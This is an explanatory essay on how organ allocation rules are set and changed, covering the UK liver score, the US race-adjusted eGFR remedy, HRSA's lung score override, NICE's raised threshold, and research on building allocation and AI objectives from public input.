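PSC Support had already complained that changes agreed by NHSBT's own advisers had gone more than five years without being implemented, and it called for better computer systems. Until a new scheme has been shown to work, the charity wants local doctors to keep control of the livers that the TBS does not cover, because some doctors have used these livers to help patients left waiting under the TBS.

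The 2019 software error took only eight days to fix because nobody wanted to keep it. Changing the goal redirects livers from some patients to others, so it needs consultation and new simulations. But that doesn't explain why changes everyone had agreed on were delayed for five years.

### A race adjustment in a kidney test

In the US, the harm came from the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a number that doctors had calculated before the allocation rule used it. It is an estimate of how well a patient's kidneys filter blood, based on creatinine level, age and sex. A lower eGFR means worse kidney function. Adults not yet on dialysis start to earn waiting time on the kidney list once their eGFR falls to 20.

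For years, common versions of the formula raised the result for Black patients by about 16% to 18%, according to HCPLive. Studies in the 1990s had found higher average creatinine in Black participants, which researchers attributed to greater muscle mass. Medical bodies have since abandoned that assumption.

With an adjustment of 16%, a Black patient whose eGFR would otherwise be 18 gets a result of 18 × 1.16 = 20.9. That is above the cutoff of 20, so she doesn't qualify, while a white patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test does. She has to wait until her unadjusted eGFR falls to 20 ÷ 1.16 = 17.2. If it falls by 2 a year, she qualifies about 1.4 years late. Patients get one point for each year of waiting time, so she has about 1.4 fewer points than she should for as long as she is on the list. The adjustment could also delay her referral to a kidney specialist.

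National guidelines dropped the adjustment in 2021, and the OPTN banned it for transplant listing from 27 July 2022. The ban protected future patients, but those already on the list still had the wrong starting date. In December 2022 the OPTN's board voted unanimously to correct those dates, according to the OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. The policy took effect on 5 January 2023 and gave every kidney transplant centre a year to comply.

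Centres had to tell all their kidney candidates about the policy and check every Black candidate's records for evidence that the adjustment had delayed them. Where they found it, they had to apply to the OPTN for an earlier start to the candidate's waiting time. For example, if a woman joined the list in 2021 but a 2019 blood test gives an eGFR of 19 without the adjustment, her waiting time can start in 2019. Centres also had to tell candidates the result of the check and confirm to the OPTN that they had completed these steps.

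### The results of restoring lost time

A study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026 examined the effect of giving candidates extra waiting time. By June 2025, more than 21,000 candidates had received it, and half of them gained at least 1.7 years. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group whose researchers led the study, announced the results in *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*. It reported 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. Transplant rates rose both for patients who joined the list before starting dialysis and for those who joined afterwards.

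The increase looks small beside a gain of 1.7 years, partly because it is an average over all Black candidates, including the many who received no credit. The researchers compared transplant rates by race before and after the policy, using data on more than 181,000 adults. Comparing by race gives stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison alone, but other changes that affected Black candidates in the same years could have contributed. Epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026) describes the increase as short-term. The study's senior author, Martha Pavlakis, chaired the OPTN's kidney committee while centres were carrying out the policy. A separate analysis by Jesse Schold, described by CU Anschutz, also found that patients who received credit had higher transplant rates.

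It is less certain how many of the affected patients the policy reached. Particle.news' *OPTN Lookback to Fix Race-Based Kidney Test Boosted Black Transplants*, a summary by a news aggregator, puts it at fewer than a third of eligible Black candidates and attributes this to late diagnoses and centres' uneven ability to find old laboratory results. Schold's figure is 32% of all Black candidates' listings in the first year, which would be a higher share of those eligible, because some Black candidates never lost any waiting time. Patients whose old blood tests nobody could find had no way to prove how much waiting time they had lost, and people who had seldom seen a doctor were the least likely to have such tests.

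The policy created no extra kidneys, so some other patients must have waited longer. According to the same summary, transplant rates for non-Black candidates did not change significantly, which suggests that the added waiting was spread thinly over a large group. Those patients had done nothing wrong, but part of their lead on the waiting list came from a faulty formula.

The OPTN's compliance committee later concluded that centres needed clearer instructions. In June 2025 the Minority Affairs Committee asked the board to require written procedures for confirming each candidate's race, searching for old records and notifying patients (Poff, 2025, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*). The existing rule did not explicitly require centres to tell people who joined the list after the first deadline whether they had been found eligible. The proposal would require this, and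 would give centres ten business days to pass on the OPTN's answer to any request.

Race has to stay in the records for the repair to work, because the formula's error depended on how doctors had classified a patient. A Black candidate whom a hospital has registered as white gets no check, and commenters on the proposal worried about candidates of mixed background.

### Lawsuits against the network

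At least ten people have sued UNOS over the adjustment since 2023, according to Word In Black (2026). In Los Angeles, Anthony Randall brought a proposed class action against UNOS and the hospital Cedars-Sinai. He alleges that UNOS permitted and encouraged the adjustment for years, even though evidence had emerged by 2011 that it lacked a scientific basis, according to a case summary from Midpage (2024). In February 2026 the judge was considering whether the case could go ahead on behalf of thousands of patients (Daily Journal, *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit*, 2026).

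The same month, a federal judge in Georgia refused to dismiss a Black veteran's claim against UNOS under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes (Caulder, 2026, *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit*). The ruling doesn't decide whether UNOS broke the law.

UNOS argues that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals should calculate the scores, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*. That may matter in court, since doctors and laboratories chose the formula. But it is unconvincing as a way to run an allocation system, because the OPTN had made eGFR the test for earning waiting time, and it showed that it could control which formula hospitals used when it finally banned the adjustment in 2022.

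### Why consultation missed both problems

People who comment on a draft rule can respond only to what they see in it, and the race adjustment was not in the kidney rule. The OPTN's forecasts by race could not reveal it either, because the simulations started from the waiting time that candidates already had. They treated any delay in earning that time as an ordinary fact about the patient.

The liver scheme's five-year window was part of the rule, but it looked like a technical detail. At the launch, PSC Support's *National Liver Offering Scheme Introduced* told patients to expect a letter about a system that would match livers "in a more in-depth way". Few people would guess from this that the scheme gave no weight to any years a young patient might live beyond the first five. NHSBT had compared the options by total deaths and total life years, which don't show which patients lose. Patients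 also had no vote. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups* gives the votes on the liver group to the transplant centres and a representative for children. NHSBT has since recruited patient partners for all its organ groups and changed the rules so that meetings are valid only if they are present.

Both discoveries depended on records that covered far more patients than any doctor sees. The UK's transplant registry and published monitoring reports let outsiders follow what happened to each group, and researchers could calculate scores for one unit's patients and compare them by age. In the US, the national list recorded each candidate's race and starting date, which helped centres find people to check, and old laboratory results showed how much waiting time to restore. Younger liver patients can't get a similar remedy, because an earlier starting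 date would not make up for years of illness.

Records alone didn't lead to change, however. The evidence that Randall cites against the race adjustment was 11 years old when the OPTN acted. NHSBT's monitoring mainly tracked survival and deaths, which the scheme was meant to improve, and patients had to insist that years of illness on the list mattered too. Their accounts of the wait complemented the researchers' evidence that age affected the score.

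Some harms are much easier to find. On 2 December 2026 NHSBT announced that children would get far higher priority for adult donor hearts from the following week, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). Doctors and families had complained that children were waiting five times as long as adults. The cause could be found without a statistical model, because the old rule explicitly placed children behind adults whenever the donor was 16 or older.

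## When a higher authority changes the rule

The OPTN itself decided to restore lost waiting time to Black kidney candidates, and NHSBT itself decided to replace its liver score. Two other recent changes were overrides, in which a government pushed for a change that most of the people consulted opposed. In November 2025 the OPTN's board, under pressure from HRSA, gave distance more weight in the lung score, although its lung committee had unanimously advised against it. Eleven days later the UK government announced a trade deal in which it promised the United States that NICE would accept higher prices for medicines.

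### Organs that skip the list

The organisation that recovers a lung allocates it out of sequence if it gives the lung to someone before offering it to every patient higher on the list.

Organisations placing organs usually skip patients to save time. Hospitals get an hour to answer the first round of offers and then 30 minutes for each candidate, even if several candidates are at the same hospital. A lung committee member calculated that offers to the first 20 candidates could take 11 hours, according to OPTN minutes from 17 November 2025. Sometimes a transplant team also accepts a lung and backs out late. An organisation that fears losing the lung may then call a hospital that it expects to say yes. A committee member argued that some skipping is necessary to keep organs from going to waste. But every patient who is passed over loses an offer they were due under the published rule.

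HRSA told the committee that one in five organs of all kinds had gone out of sequence in the previous year, and that this had affected about 90% of patients on the waiting lists. In 2024, about 15% of lungs went out of sequence.

HRSA linked the rise in skipped patients for lungs to the composite allocation score, which replaced the old borders in 2023. The top of a list can now include patients at hospitals across a wide area, and the organisation has to deal with all those hospitals. The number of hospitals on each list had grown by 50% since the change, according to OPTN (2025) minutes from 7 November. HRSA also pointed out that compliance had fallen in the Northeast and Midwest, where the new score changed allocation most, but not in the West, where it changed little. This regional pattern is better evidence than a national before-and-after comparison, but it doesn't show why the organisations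 skipped people. Under the same score, some had cut the practice by hiring staff and managing their lists better, while others had not.

### The pause on other organs

In July 2025 HRSA had already stopped the OPTN from developing similar scores for other organs. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025) explained that the OPTN should deal with known problems in its existing policies before it wrote new ones. That September, Raymond Lynch, who heads HRSA's organ transplant branch, told the board in *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets* (2025) that the main reason was practical, because the OPTN was short of money and had more urgent work to do on patient safety.

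Lynch also set conditions for starting again. The OPTN would have to submit a plan to reduce out-of-sequence allocation of lungs, and another to monitor the next organ to get a continuous score, such as the heart. Committees for other organs had spent years on work that was now on hold, which gave the board a reason unrelated to lung patients to change the lung score. Board members discussed this before they voted.

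Lynch's memo also shows that the OPTN had no official definition of an offer and that its data might not include every offer hospitals received. Nobody had decided how to count a list on which some hospitals replied but none accepted, or an organ that appeared on several lists at once. In January 2026 officials were still reviewing a draft definition, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026). The board was due to discuss an offer policy in August, before sending it for public comment in September. The OPTN therefore changed the weights to reduce a problem it had not finished defining, although its records of acceptances and transplants were good enough to show that the problem was real.

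### Three weeks to a vote

The lung committee saw preliminary simulations of a higher efficiency weight on 30 October 2025, at a meeting called to prepare advice for the board a week later (OPTN (2025) minutes). The board then asked for a full proposal by 20 November. The kidney committee, by contrast, had waited about five months for answers to one set of questions.

The committee responded with a four-part plan, according to minutes from 13 November (OPTN, 2025). It would keep looking for a policy that put fewer hospitals at the top of each list without causing more deaths. A group covering all organs would address out-of-sequence allocation as a whole. The OPTN would carry out efficiency measures that the board had already approved, and a short trial would test a higher efficiency weight.

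On 17 November the members compared three options, each with a new scale for turning distance into points:

| Distance scale | Efficiency weight | Hospitals in the first 25 places (median) | Simulated deaths on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing scale | 10% | 16 | – |
| Half the points between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles | 18% | 14 | Stable |
| A quarter of the points between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles | 15% | 14 | Slight rise, within the margin of error |
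| Full points up to 100 nautical miles, a quarter between 400 and 1,000 | 10% | 15 | Starting to rise |

All three cut the distance that lungs travelled by about 100 nautical miles. They also slightly reduced transplant rates for children and possibly for the shortest adults, who are mostly women and already wait longer. A representative of the registry that ran the simulations warned that the change could backfire and lead to more lungs going out of sequence. If short patients and those with type O blood got fewer offers through the list, hospitals might look for other ways to get them lungs.

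HRSA's representative said about two months of data would show whether a change was working. Another attendee said the OPTN could withdraw the change or adjust another part of the policy if it hurt a particular group. The registry's representative doubted that harm would show up so soon. Deaths on the lung list are rare enough that a real increase in a small group could look like chance for a long time. Patients might also survive a longer wait but be much sicker by the time of the operation, which a count of deaths would not show.

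Several members wanted another three to six months of data, because out-of-sequence allocation had been falling for two months without any change to the score. All 12 who voted chose to leave the weights alone and keep monitoring. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if the board insisted on one. Nine picked the 15% weight with the second scale, and three abstained.

Three days later the board voted 30 to 2 for 15%. It had heard the objections, and the minutes (OPTN, 2025) record the committee's unanimous discomfort and its fallback choice. They also record that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs had fallen almost to its level before the 2023 score. Some board members worried that organisations were behaving better only because HRSA was watching them. That worry was reasonable, but the monitoring period the committee had asked for could have tested whether it was correct.

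### What five points can do

The board took the five extra points from every other part of the score in proportion, so each of the other weights fell by about 5.6%:

| Consideration | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 25 | 23.61 |
| Post-transplant outcome | 25 | 23.61 |
| Candidate biology | 15 | 14.17 |
| Patient access | 25 | 23.61 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 |

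The small cut to each medical consideration can change who gets a lung. Suppose two candidates each rate 0.3 on waiting-list survival, 0.7 on outcome and 0 on patient access. A is hard to match (0.60 on biology) and far from the donor (0.20 on efficiency). B is easier to match (0.25 on biology) and closer (0.70 on efficiency).

| | A, old | B, old | A, new | B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 7.50 | 7.50 | 7.08 | 7.08 |
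| Outcome | 17.50 | 17.50 | 16.53 | 16.53 |
| Biology | 9.00 | 3.75 | 8.50 | 3.54 |
| Efficiency | 2.00 | 7.00 | 3.00 | 10.50 |
| Total | 36.00 | 35.75 | 35.11 | 37.65 |

A used to get the first offer, and now B does. Under the old weights, B's efficiency rating had to be at least 0.525 higher than A's to make up for the difference in biology. Under the new weights, it has to be at least 0.33 higher. The two patients are equally urgent and would do equally well after a transplant, so the result of the change is that the lung travels a shorter distance and A, who can accept fewer donors, keeps waiting.

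These ratings are invented, and the example changes only the weight. In reality, the OPTN also replaced its two distance scales with one, according to its *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect*, so a candidate's efficiency rating may have changed too. The board's resolution, as recorded in the minutes, mentions only the weight.

### An emergency with a five-month wait

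The board used its emergency power to act before consulting the public. Its resolution required public comment within six months of the change taking effect, and the change lapses after 12 months unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it.

The new score took effect on 7 May 2026, more than five months after the vote. Comments opened on 20 May and closed on 3 July, according to OPTN (2026) minutes. That 44-day period would have fitted easily between the vote and the launch, so the emergency route taken in 2025 did not get the new score to patients any sooner than an ordinary comment period could have allowed. Its main effect was that people commented on a rule already in force. The OPTN had a stronger case for acting first in 2017, when the Holman lawsuit challenged a border that it could not defend.

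In February the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient charity, had written to HRSA and the OPTN with the support of 17 other groups. The groups asked when the public could comment, when the change would start and why the board had rejected its experts' advice. Patients on the list could not tell how or when their scores would change.

When the comment period opened, HRSA said in its summary that the change should shorten travel, simplify allocation and improve compliance, but would "not completely alleviate" out-of-sequence allocation. It did not mention the committee's vote in the summary. In the published comments, the University of Minnesota's lung transplant programme objected that the OPTN had not shown how large the problem was for lungs or that the new weight would fix it. Infinite Legacy, which recovers organs and so has to work through these lists, supported greater efficiency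 but not at the expense of medical urgency. LifeLink of Georgia, another organ recovery organisation, accepted that the board had the right to decide, but asked it to acknowledge the committee's advice, explain why it had departed from that advice, and set out how it would monitor for harm.

The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation also opposed the change. The Lung Transplant Foundation reported that nearly 350 people had sent comments through its website before the final days. Many used the same template letter, so the comments show that a lot of patients were worried but add little independent evidence. The foundation's *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026) also overstated one point, telling supporters that initial modelling suggested more deaths among high-risk patients. In the simulation of the 15% option, the increase in deaths was too small to distinguish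 from chance.

Commenters had little data for judging the emergency change. On 5 June a board member asked for public figures on out-of-sequence allocation for each organ to help them, and HRSA's data lead replied that her team was still building these, according to OPTN (2026) minutes. Another member had noticed that no new comments had appeared since 22 May. HRSA found that a fault on the web page was hiding newer comments and told its contractors to fix it.

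The board had not announced a decision by the end of August 2026. Neither its July agenda (OPTN (2026)) nor its August agenda (OPTN (2026)) lists a vote on lungs, although both include a closed session. If the board does nothing, the old weights should return on 7 May 2027.

### A trade deal and the price of a QALY

NICE had used a cost-effectiveness threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY for more than two decades. On 1 December 2025 the UK government announced that it would raise it to £25,000 to £35,000 as part of a deal on medicines with the US. In return, the US agreed to spare British medicines from new tariffs. The higher threshold took effect in April 2026. Ministers also took the power to set the threshold, while NICE continued to judge each treatment against it.

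The government consulted on the legal changes after it had announced the deal. It received 203 responses, of which 53% opposed one of the two disputed proposals and 76% opposed the other. The government went ahead with the changes. As with comments on organ policy, the responses came only from those who chose to take part, but the government failed to persuade most of them.

NICE estimated that the higher threshold would let it recommend three to five more medicines or new uses of medicines each year. It already recommends about 70 treatments a year and turns down about seven, so the change could roughly halve the number it refuses.

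The change also affects drugs that NICE would have approved anyway. If a drug adds 1.5 QALYs per patient, the highest extra cost NICE would normally accept rises from £45,000 to £52,500. The company can then ask for up to £7,500 more per patient for the same drug, and patients gain nothing from the higher price.

Unless ministers add enough money to the health budget, the NHS has to cover the difference by cutting back on other care. Health economists at the University of York estimated in 2015 that the NHS produced an extra QALY for roughly every £13,000 it spent on existing services. If that is still about right, spending £35,000 on a drug to gain one QALY means giving up about 2.7 QALYs elsewhere, compared with 2.3 at the old upper limit of £30,000. Economists who work with the drug industry have disputed the estimate, and inflation alone would have raised it. But the true cost would have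 to be almost three times as high for a drug at the new upper limit to produce as much health as it displaced.

The patients who lose that other care are hard to identify. Some participants in NICE's 2025 dialogue on severity proposed raising the normal limit even after learning about this displacement, so an informed public would not necessarily reject the government's policy.

### Who should have the last word

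Elected politicians have a strong claim to decide how much a country spends on medicines. The choice affects taxes, other public services and, in this case, exporters, and voters can remove ministers who get it wrong. NICE's first chairman had also disclaimed any special authority over values. Inflation is a weaker argument for the change. It had cut the real value of the old range by more than a third, but the threshold is supposed to reflect what the NHS could achieve with the money elsewhere, and this doesn't automatically rise with prices.

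The deal mixed trade policy with the question of how much the NHS should spend to gain a year of healthy life. Avoiding tariffs may well have been worth a lot of money to Britain, but it did not make a year of healthy life any cheaper for the NHS to produce. A government that wanted to protect its exporters could have paid for that openly from a trade budget. By changing NICE's threshold instead, it risked leaving some patients worse off without their ever knowing it. The new power also gives drug companies and foreign governments a reason to lobby ministers over the threshold. When Glaxo Wellcome threatened to leave the UK over its flu drug in 1999, ministers could back NICE and leave the decision to it. On the other hand, a threshold applies to every drug, so ministers who change it can't favour a single company as easily as they could by deciding on its product.

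HRSA's case rested more on compliance. If about one lung in seven goes to someone out of turn, the committee's weights don't fully determine who gets a transplant, and a slightly worse ranking that organisations follow might be fairer than a better one that they ignore. HRSA also told the committee that the OPTN now faced legal liability for out-of-sequence allocation, and that growing legal costs were taking money from patients. Congress had made HRSA responsible for overseeing the network, and the board was newly elected and independent of the contractor that runs the system. A specialist committee should not have a veto over such a body, particularly when the committee's members work for hospitals that compete for the same organs. But the Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes* notes that lung recipients on the committee opposed the change too.

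HRSA's case is weakest on whether the new weights were the right remedy. Compliance was already improving, the OPTN had not yet tried the efficiency measures it had approved, and much of the delay came from response times, which the new score does not change. In the simulation, the number of hospitals near the top of the list fell only from 16 to 14. Nobody had shown how many fewer lungs would be allocated out of sequence as a result.

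| | Lung score | NICE threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Public comment opened 13 days after the change took effect | Consultation came before the change took effect but after the government had promised it |
| Main reason given | Simpler allocation and better compliance | A trade deal and access to new medicines |
| Evidence | Simulated effects on deaths, travel and several groups of patients | An estimate of extra approvals |
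| Legal basis | An existing emergency power, with a 12-month limit | A new power for ministers to set the threshold |

The OPTN was more open about its evidence. Its public minutes record the options, the forecasts and the votes, including the advice that the board rejected, which is why the charities could dispute the decision in such detail. The British government allowed objections before the new range applied, but it had already made a commitment to another country, so objections could have changed the outcome only if they were strong enough to make it reopen a trade deal.

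The difference between the two legal bases matters most if the changes turn out badly. To keep the 15% weight, the OPTN's board has to vote again after reading the comments. By then it should have a year of data on who received lungs. The UK threshold has no such deadline, and anyone who wants it lowered will have to persuade a minister.

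## Trials of participatory objectives in AI

NICE and the OPTN ask people for advice and then write the rules themselves. AI researchers have tried turning people's answers directly into a formula or training data, with a program acting on the result. The first of these trials concerned kidneys, and AI companies later ran their own exercises for language models.

### Learning weights for a kidney exchange

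Some patients have a relative or friend who would give them a kidney but is not a medical match. In a kidney exchange, such pairs swap donors, so that each patient receives a kidney from another pair's donor. Finding the set of swaps that helps the most patients is a hard computing problem, and exchanges in the US, the UK and the Netherlands use algorithms that AI researchers developed. Several sets of swaps often tie for helping the most patients, and the standard algorithm picks one of them arbitrarily. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used ordinary people's views to break these ties. Most later research on learning kidney priorities from people's choices builds on their method.

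The researchers first paid 100 people on an online marketplace to name four facts about patients that a kidney policy should take into account and four that it should not. Age came up 80 times as something to take into account, although the instructions had given it as an example. Health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, came up 53 times, general health 44, dependants 18, criminal record 9 and contribution to society 7. The researchers kept the top three. The considerations closest to the Seattle committee's dropped out because few people thought of them, but more might have approved of them if asked directly.

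A second group of 289 people then chose between invented patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, drank one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Everyone judged all 28 possible pairs of the resulting eight kinds of patient.

To turn the 8,092 choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each kind of patient a score, p. The chance that a person chooses patient i over patient j is:

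p(i) ÷ (p(i) + p(j))

| Patient | How often people chose them | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, past cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, heavy drinker, past cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, light drinker, past cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
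| 70, heavy drinker, past cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

The model predicts that people will choose the first patient over the second 81% of the time (1 ÷ 1.236). That doesn't mean saving the first is four times as important. If everyone preferred the first patient only slightly, they would all still choose that patient, and the gap between the scores would be very large.

Freedman and colleagues saw this problem and designed their algorithm so that the scores never reduce the number of transplants. It first finds the largest number of patients it can match. It then picks the set of swaps with the highest total score among those that reach this number.

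They compared the two algorithms in 20 simulations of five years each. Both matched about 62% of pairs. The standard algorithm matched all eight kinds of patient at about the same rate, while the new one matched the most popular kind nearly twice as often as the least popular. Breaking ties had a large effect on pairs whose blood types make them hard to match, such as those in which the patient has type O, and these pairs accounted for almost all of the difference.

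The researchers then replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, which kept the order but removed the large gaps. The results hardly changed, so turning choices into numbers, though doubtful, is fairly harmless in an exchange, where only the order matters. It would be riskier in something like the lung score, where the size of each weight determines how much urgency can offset distance.

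No exchange had agreed to use the weights, and the researchers advised against using them. They wanted patients, donors and hospital staff to take part in any real version, and thought whoever made the judgements should be able to ask experts about, for example, the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. Putting a 30-year-old ahead of a 70-year-old on age alone might also face the same legal objection that ended the OPTN's plan for age matching.

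### Answers that change from day to day

Freedman and colleagues surveyed each person once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether that is enough. Participants made 60 choices between pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs, with the patients and the facts about them in a different order.

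The larger of two studies analysed 52 people's choices between pairs of patients. Participants departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time on easy pairs and 12% to 14% of the time on three contested pairs. Choosing at random would give a rate of 50%. In one contested pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and supported an elderly relative, while the second would gain 20 years, had waited three and supported nobody. Only five of the 52 people answered all six pairs the same way every time.

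People took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. They wavered most when their other answers implied that they rated the two patients about equally. A formula leaves out that doubt, since it ranks one patient above the other however small the difference.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's answers from each session. Two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 83% of all possible pairs. Models of two different people, each based on all of that person's sessions, agreed on 78%. Part of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from fitting each one to only 60 answers. When the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule, models from different sessions still agreed only 89% of the time. The rest of the disagreement suggests that people's priorities,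 or at least the ones their choices reveal, shift from one session to another.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time. Models were less accurate at predicting the choices of participants whose answers changed most, and the errors grew over time. Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, while others varied without a clear pattern.

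Random changes in people's choices mostly cancel out in an average of several hundred people, so they do little damage to group weights like those from 2020, though they do more to a model of one person. But if many people simplify their thinking in the same way once they get used to the task, the average moves too, and someone has to decide whether the first session or the last counts. Keswani and colleagues think the answer depends on whether people have changed their minds or just got tired, which a record of choices can't show.

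Accounting for how stable people's preferences are has not improved predictions much so far. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) added a measure of stability to models trained on similar data from Duke University. The models predicted 86% to 92% of the group's choices correctly with or without it.

### Where simple models of choices fail

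A model can predict about 90% of choices and still misrepresent how people make them, because most pairs in these surveys combine facts at random and many are easy to decide. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public, with or without experience of kidney disease, about their reasons.

Many studies use a linear model, which gives a patient a fixed number of points for each extra dependant, year of life or year of waiting. Half of the interviewees treated at least one factor non-linearly. One thought it terrible for a child to lose a parent and did not count two children losing a parent as worse than one. Others ignored waiting time until it approached five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

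An invented example shows what a linear model does with such a view. Suppose someone thinks that having dependants matters as much as six extra years of life, however many dependants there are. A linear model fitted to this person's choices between patients with no dependants and patients with two would count each dependant as three years. It would then get both of these choices wrong:

| Choice | The person's view | The model's view |
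|---|---|---|
| One dependant, or none and 4 more years of life | 6 against 4: chooses the first | 3 against 4: chooses the second |
| Two dependants, or one and 2 more years of life | 0 against 2: chooses the second | 3 against 2: chooses the first |

A rating scale like those in the lung score could solve this by giving full points for the first dependant and none for the second. It couldn't represent the view of the two interviewees who thought dependants mattered only if either they or the patient were young, because a sum of separate scales counts each fact independently of the others.

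Four interviewees changed their minds about which facts mattered as they explained their reasons, and six were unsure of their decisions. Many said that weighing the facts best described what they did, but they could say only which facts mattered more, not by how much. The weights in a fitted model are therefore more precise than anything people told the researchers. The OPTN's lung committee had similar trouble when it compared considerations in pairs.

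The 20 interviews show that a linear model is wrong for some people and that asking people for their reasons can change their answers, but they are too few to establish how common any of this is. Thirteen interviewees thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, and many wanted a person to make the final decision. One liked the idea of letting a computer do "the cold math" to avoid feeling guilty about the result.

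### A system for deciding when to skip the list

The newest of these kidney projects gathered no input on people's values. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, October 2026) deals with out-of-sequence allocation, the practice that led HRSA to press for a change to the lung score. Kidneys deteriorate while the organisation placing them works down the list. The proposed system uses facts about the donor to predict whether a patient will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. If that looks unlikely, it recommends skipping the list.

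Two kinds of mistake are possible. The system can keep a kidney on the list when nobody near the top will take it, or it can pass over patients who would have taken it. The researchers give the first mistake a cost of 1 and the second a cost of β. If p is the chance of early acceptance, the expected costs are:

staying on the list = 1 − p
skipping the list = β × p

Skipping costs less when p is below 1 ÷ (1 + β), so the choice of β decides what happens to many kidneys:

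| β | Skip the list if p is below | A kidney with p = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | Skips the list |
| 1 | 50% | Stays on it |
| 2 | 33% | Stays on it |

The researchers set β at 0.5 for their main results, so they treated losing the chance to place a kidney quickly as twice as bad as unnecessarily passing over the patients at the top of the list. They describe β as adjustable and leave asking people for a value to future work. They suggest that studies of clinicians and organ recovery staff could inform it, but the patients who would be passed over have at least as strong a claim to be asked.

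The researchers trained the system on OPTN records of kidneys offered from 2016 to 2019 and from 2023 to mid-2025, and tested it on 21,574 held-out kidneys. It contains two models built from readable rules, such as a limit on the donor's creatinine. Each model gives a range for p. If the whole range lies on one side of the threshold, the model recommends an action. Otherwise it abstains. The system makes a decision if one model recommends an action and the other agrees or abstains.

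It decided 93.5% of the test cases and deferred the other 6.5%. People are meant to review the deferred cases, but in the study a more complex model took their place, so the results don't show how human reviewers would do.

In the test, 2,738 better-quality kidneys went to waste, and the system would have flagged 70% of them for faster placement. It would also have skipped the list for 17% of the kidneys that patients accepted within 100 offers. Together, the paper's error rates imply that about 37% of all the test kidneys would have gone out of sequence. HRSA was already alarmed when about 20% of all organs did. With a higher β, the system would skip the list less often but flag fewer of the kidneys that went to waste.

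The benefit is also less certain than the drawback. The researchers estimate that the system could have flagged about 3,700 of the kidneys that went unused in 2023. But the system doesn't choose another recipient, and some of those kidneys might not have been accepted anywhere.

The "deviate" in the title refers to cases where past practice is a poor guide. Surgeons may have refused certain kidneys for reasons that later research has undermined, and a model trained on their refusals would recommend skipping the list for similar kidneys. The researchers had an AI agent compare the system's 113 rules with medical studies. The agent suggested keeping 62, sending 43 to doctors and reversing eight. Six of the eight involved donors with acute kidney injury, whose kidneys often do well in recent studies. The researchers had told the agent to prioritize this issue, so it was likely to find examples.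 The approach still has a practical advantage, because a panel of doctors could check 113 rules but not 21,574 separate recommendations.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Companies that build language models have asked people about principles or sample replies rather than about patients. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic already trained its model, Claude, with a "constitution", a list of principles its staff had compiled. A model compares two possible replies and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the company uses many such picks as training data. The experiment replaced the staff's list with one from the public.

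About 1,000 US adults, chosen to reflect the population by age, sex, income and region, used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis groups people who vote alike, and here it found two groups. The researchers multiplied the two groups' rates of agreement with each statement and kept the statements that scored well. A statement with 75% support in both groups scores 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56, while one with 100% in one group and 50% in the other scores 0.50, although the average support is the same.

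This method stops a majority from imposing principles that a minority rejects, but it leaves out the hardest questions. For instance, the two groups disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, so the public constitution doesn't settle that question. The NICE Citizens Council's 2014 list of values had a similar gap.

Staff removed duplicate public statements, combined similar ones and rewrote them as instructions for choosing between replies. About half of the ideas in the resulting list matched Anthropic's own list. The public list put more emphasis on balanced information and accessibility for disabled people.

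The researchers trained one model on each list. The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who compared their replies found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test of social stereotypes. Most consultations never produce a measured effect on a model's behaviour, but some of this one could have come from chance differences between the two training runs.

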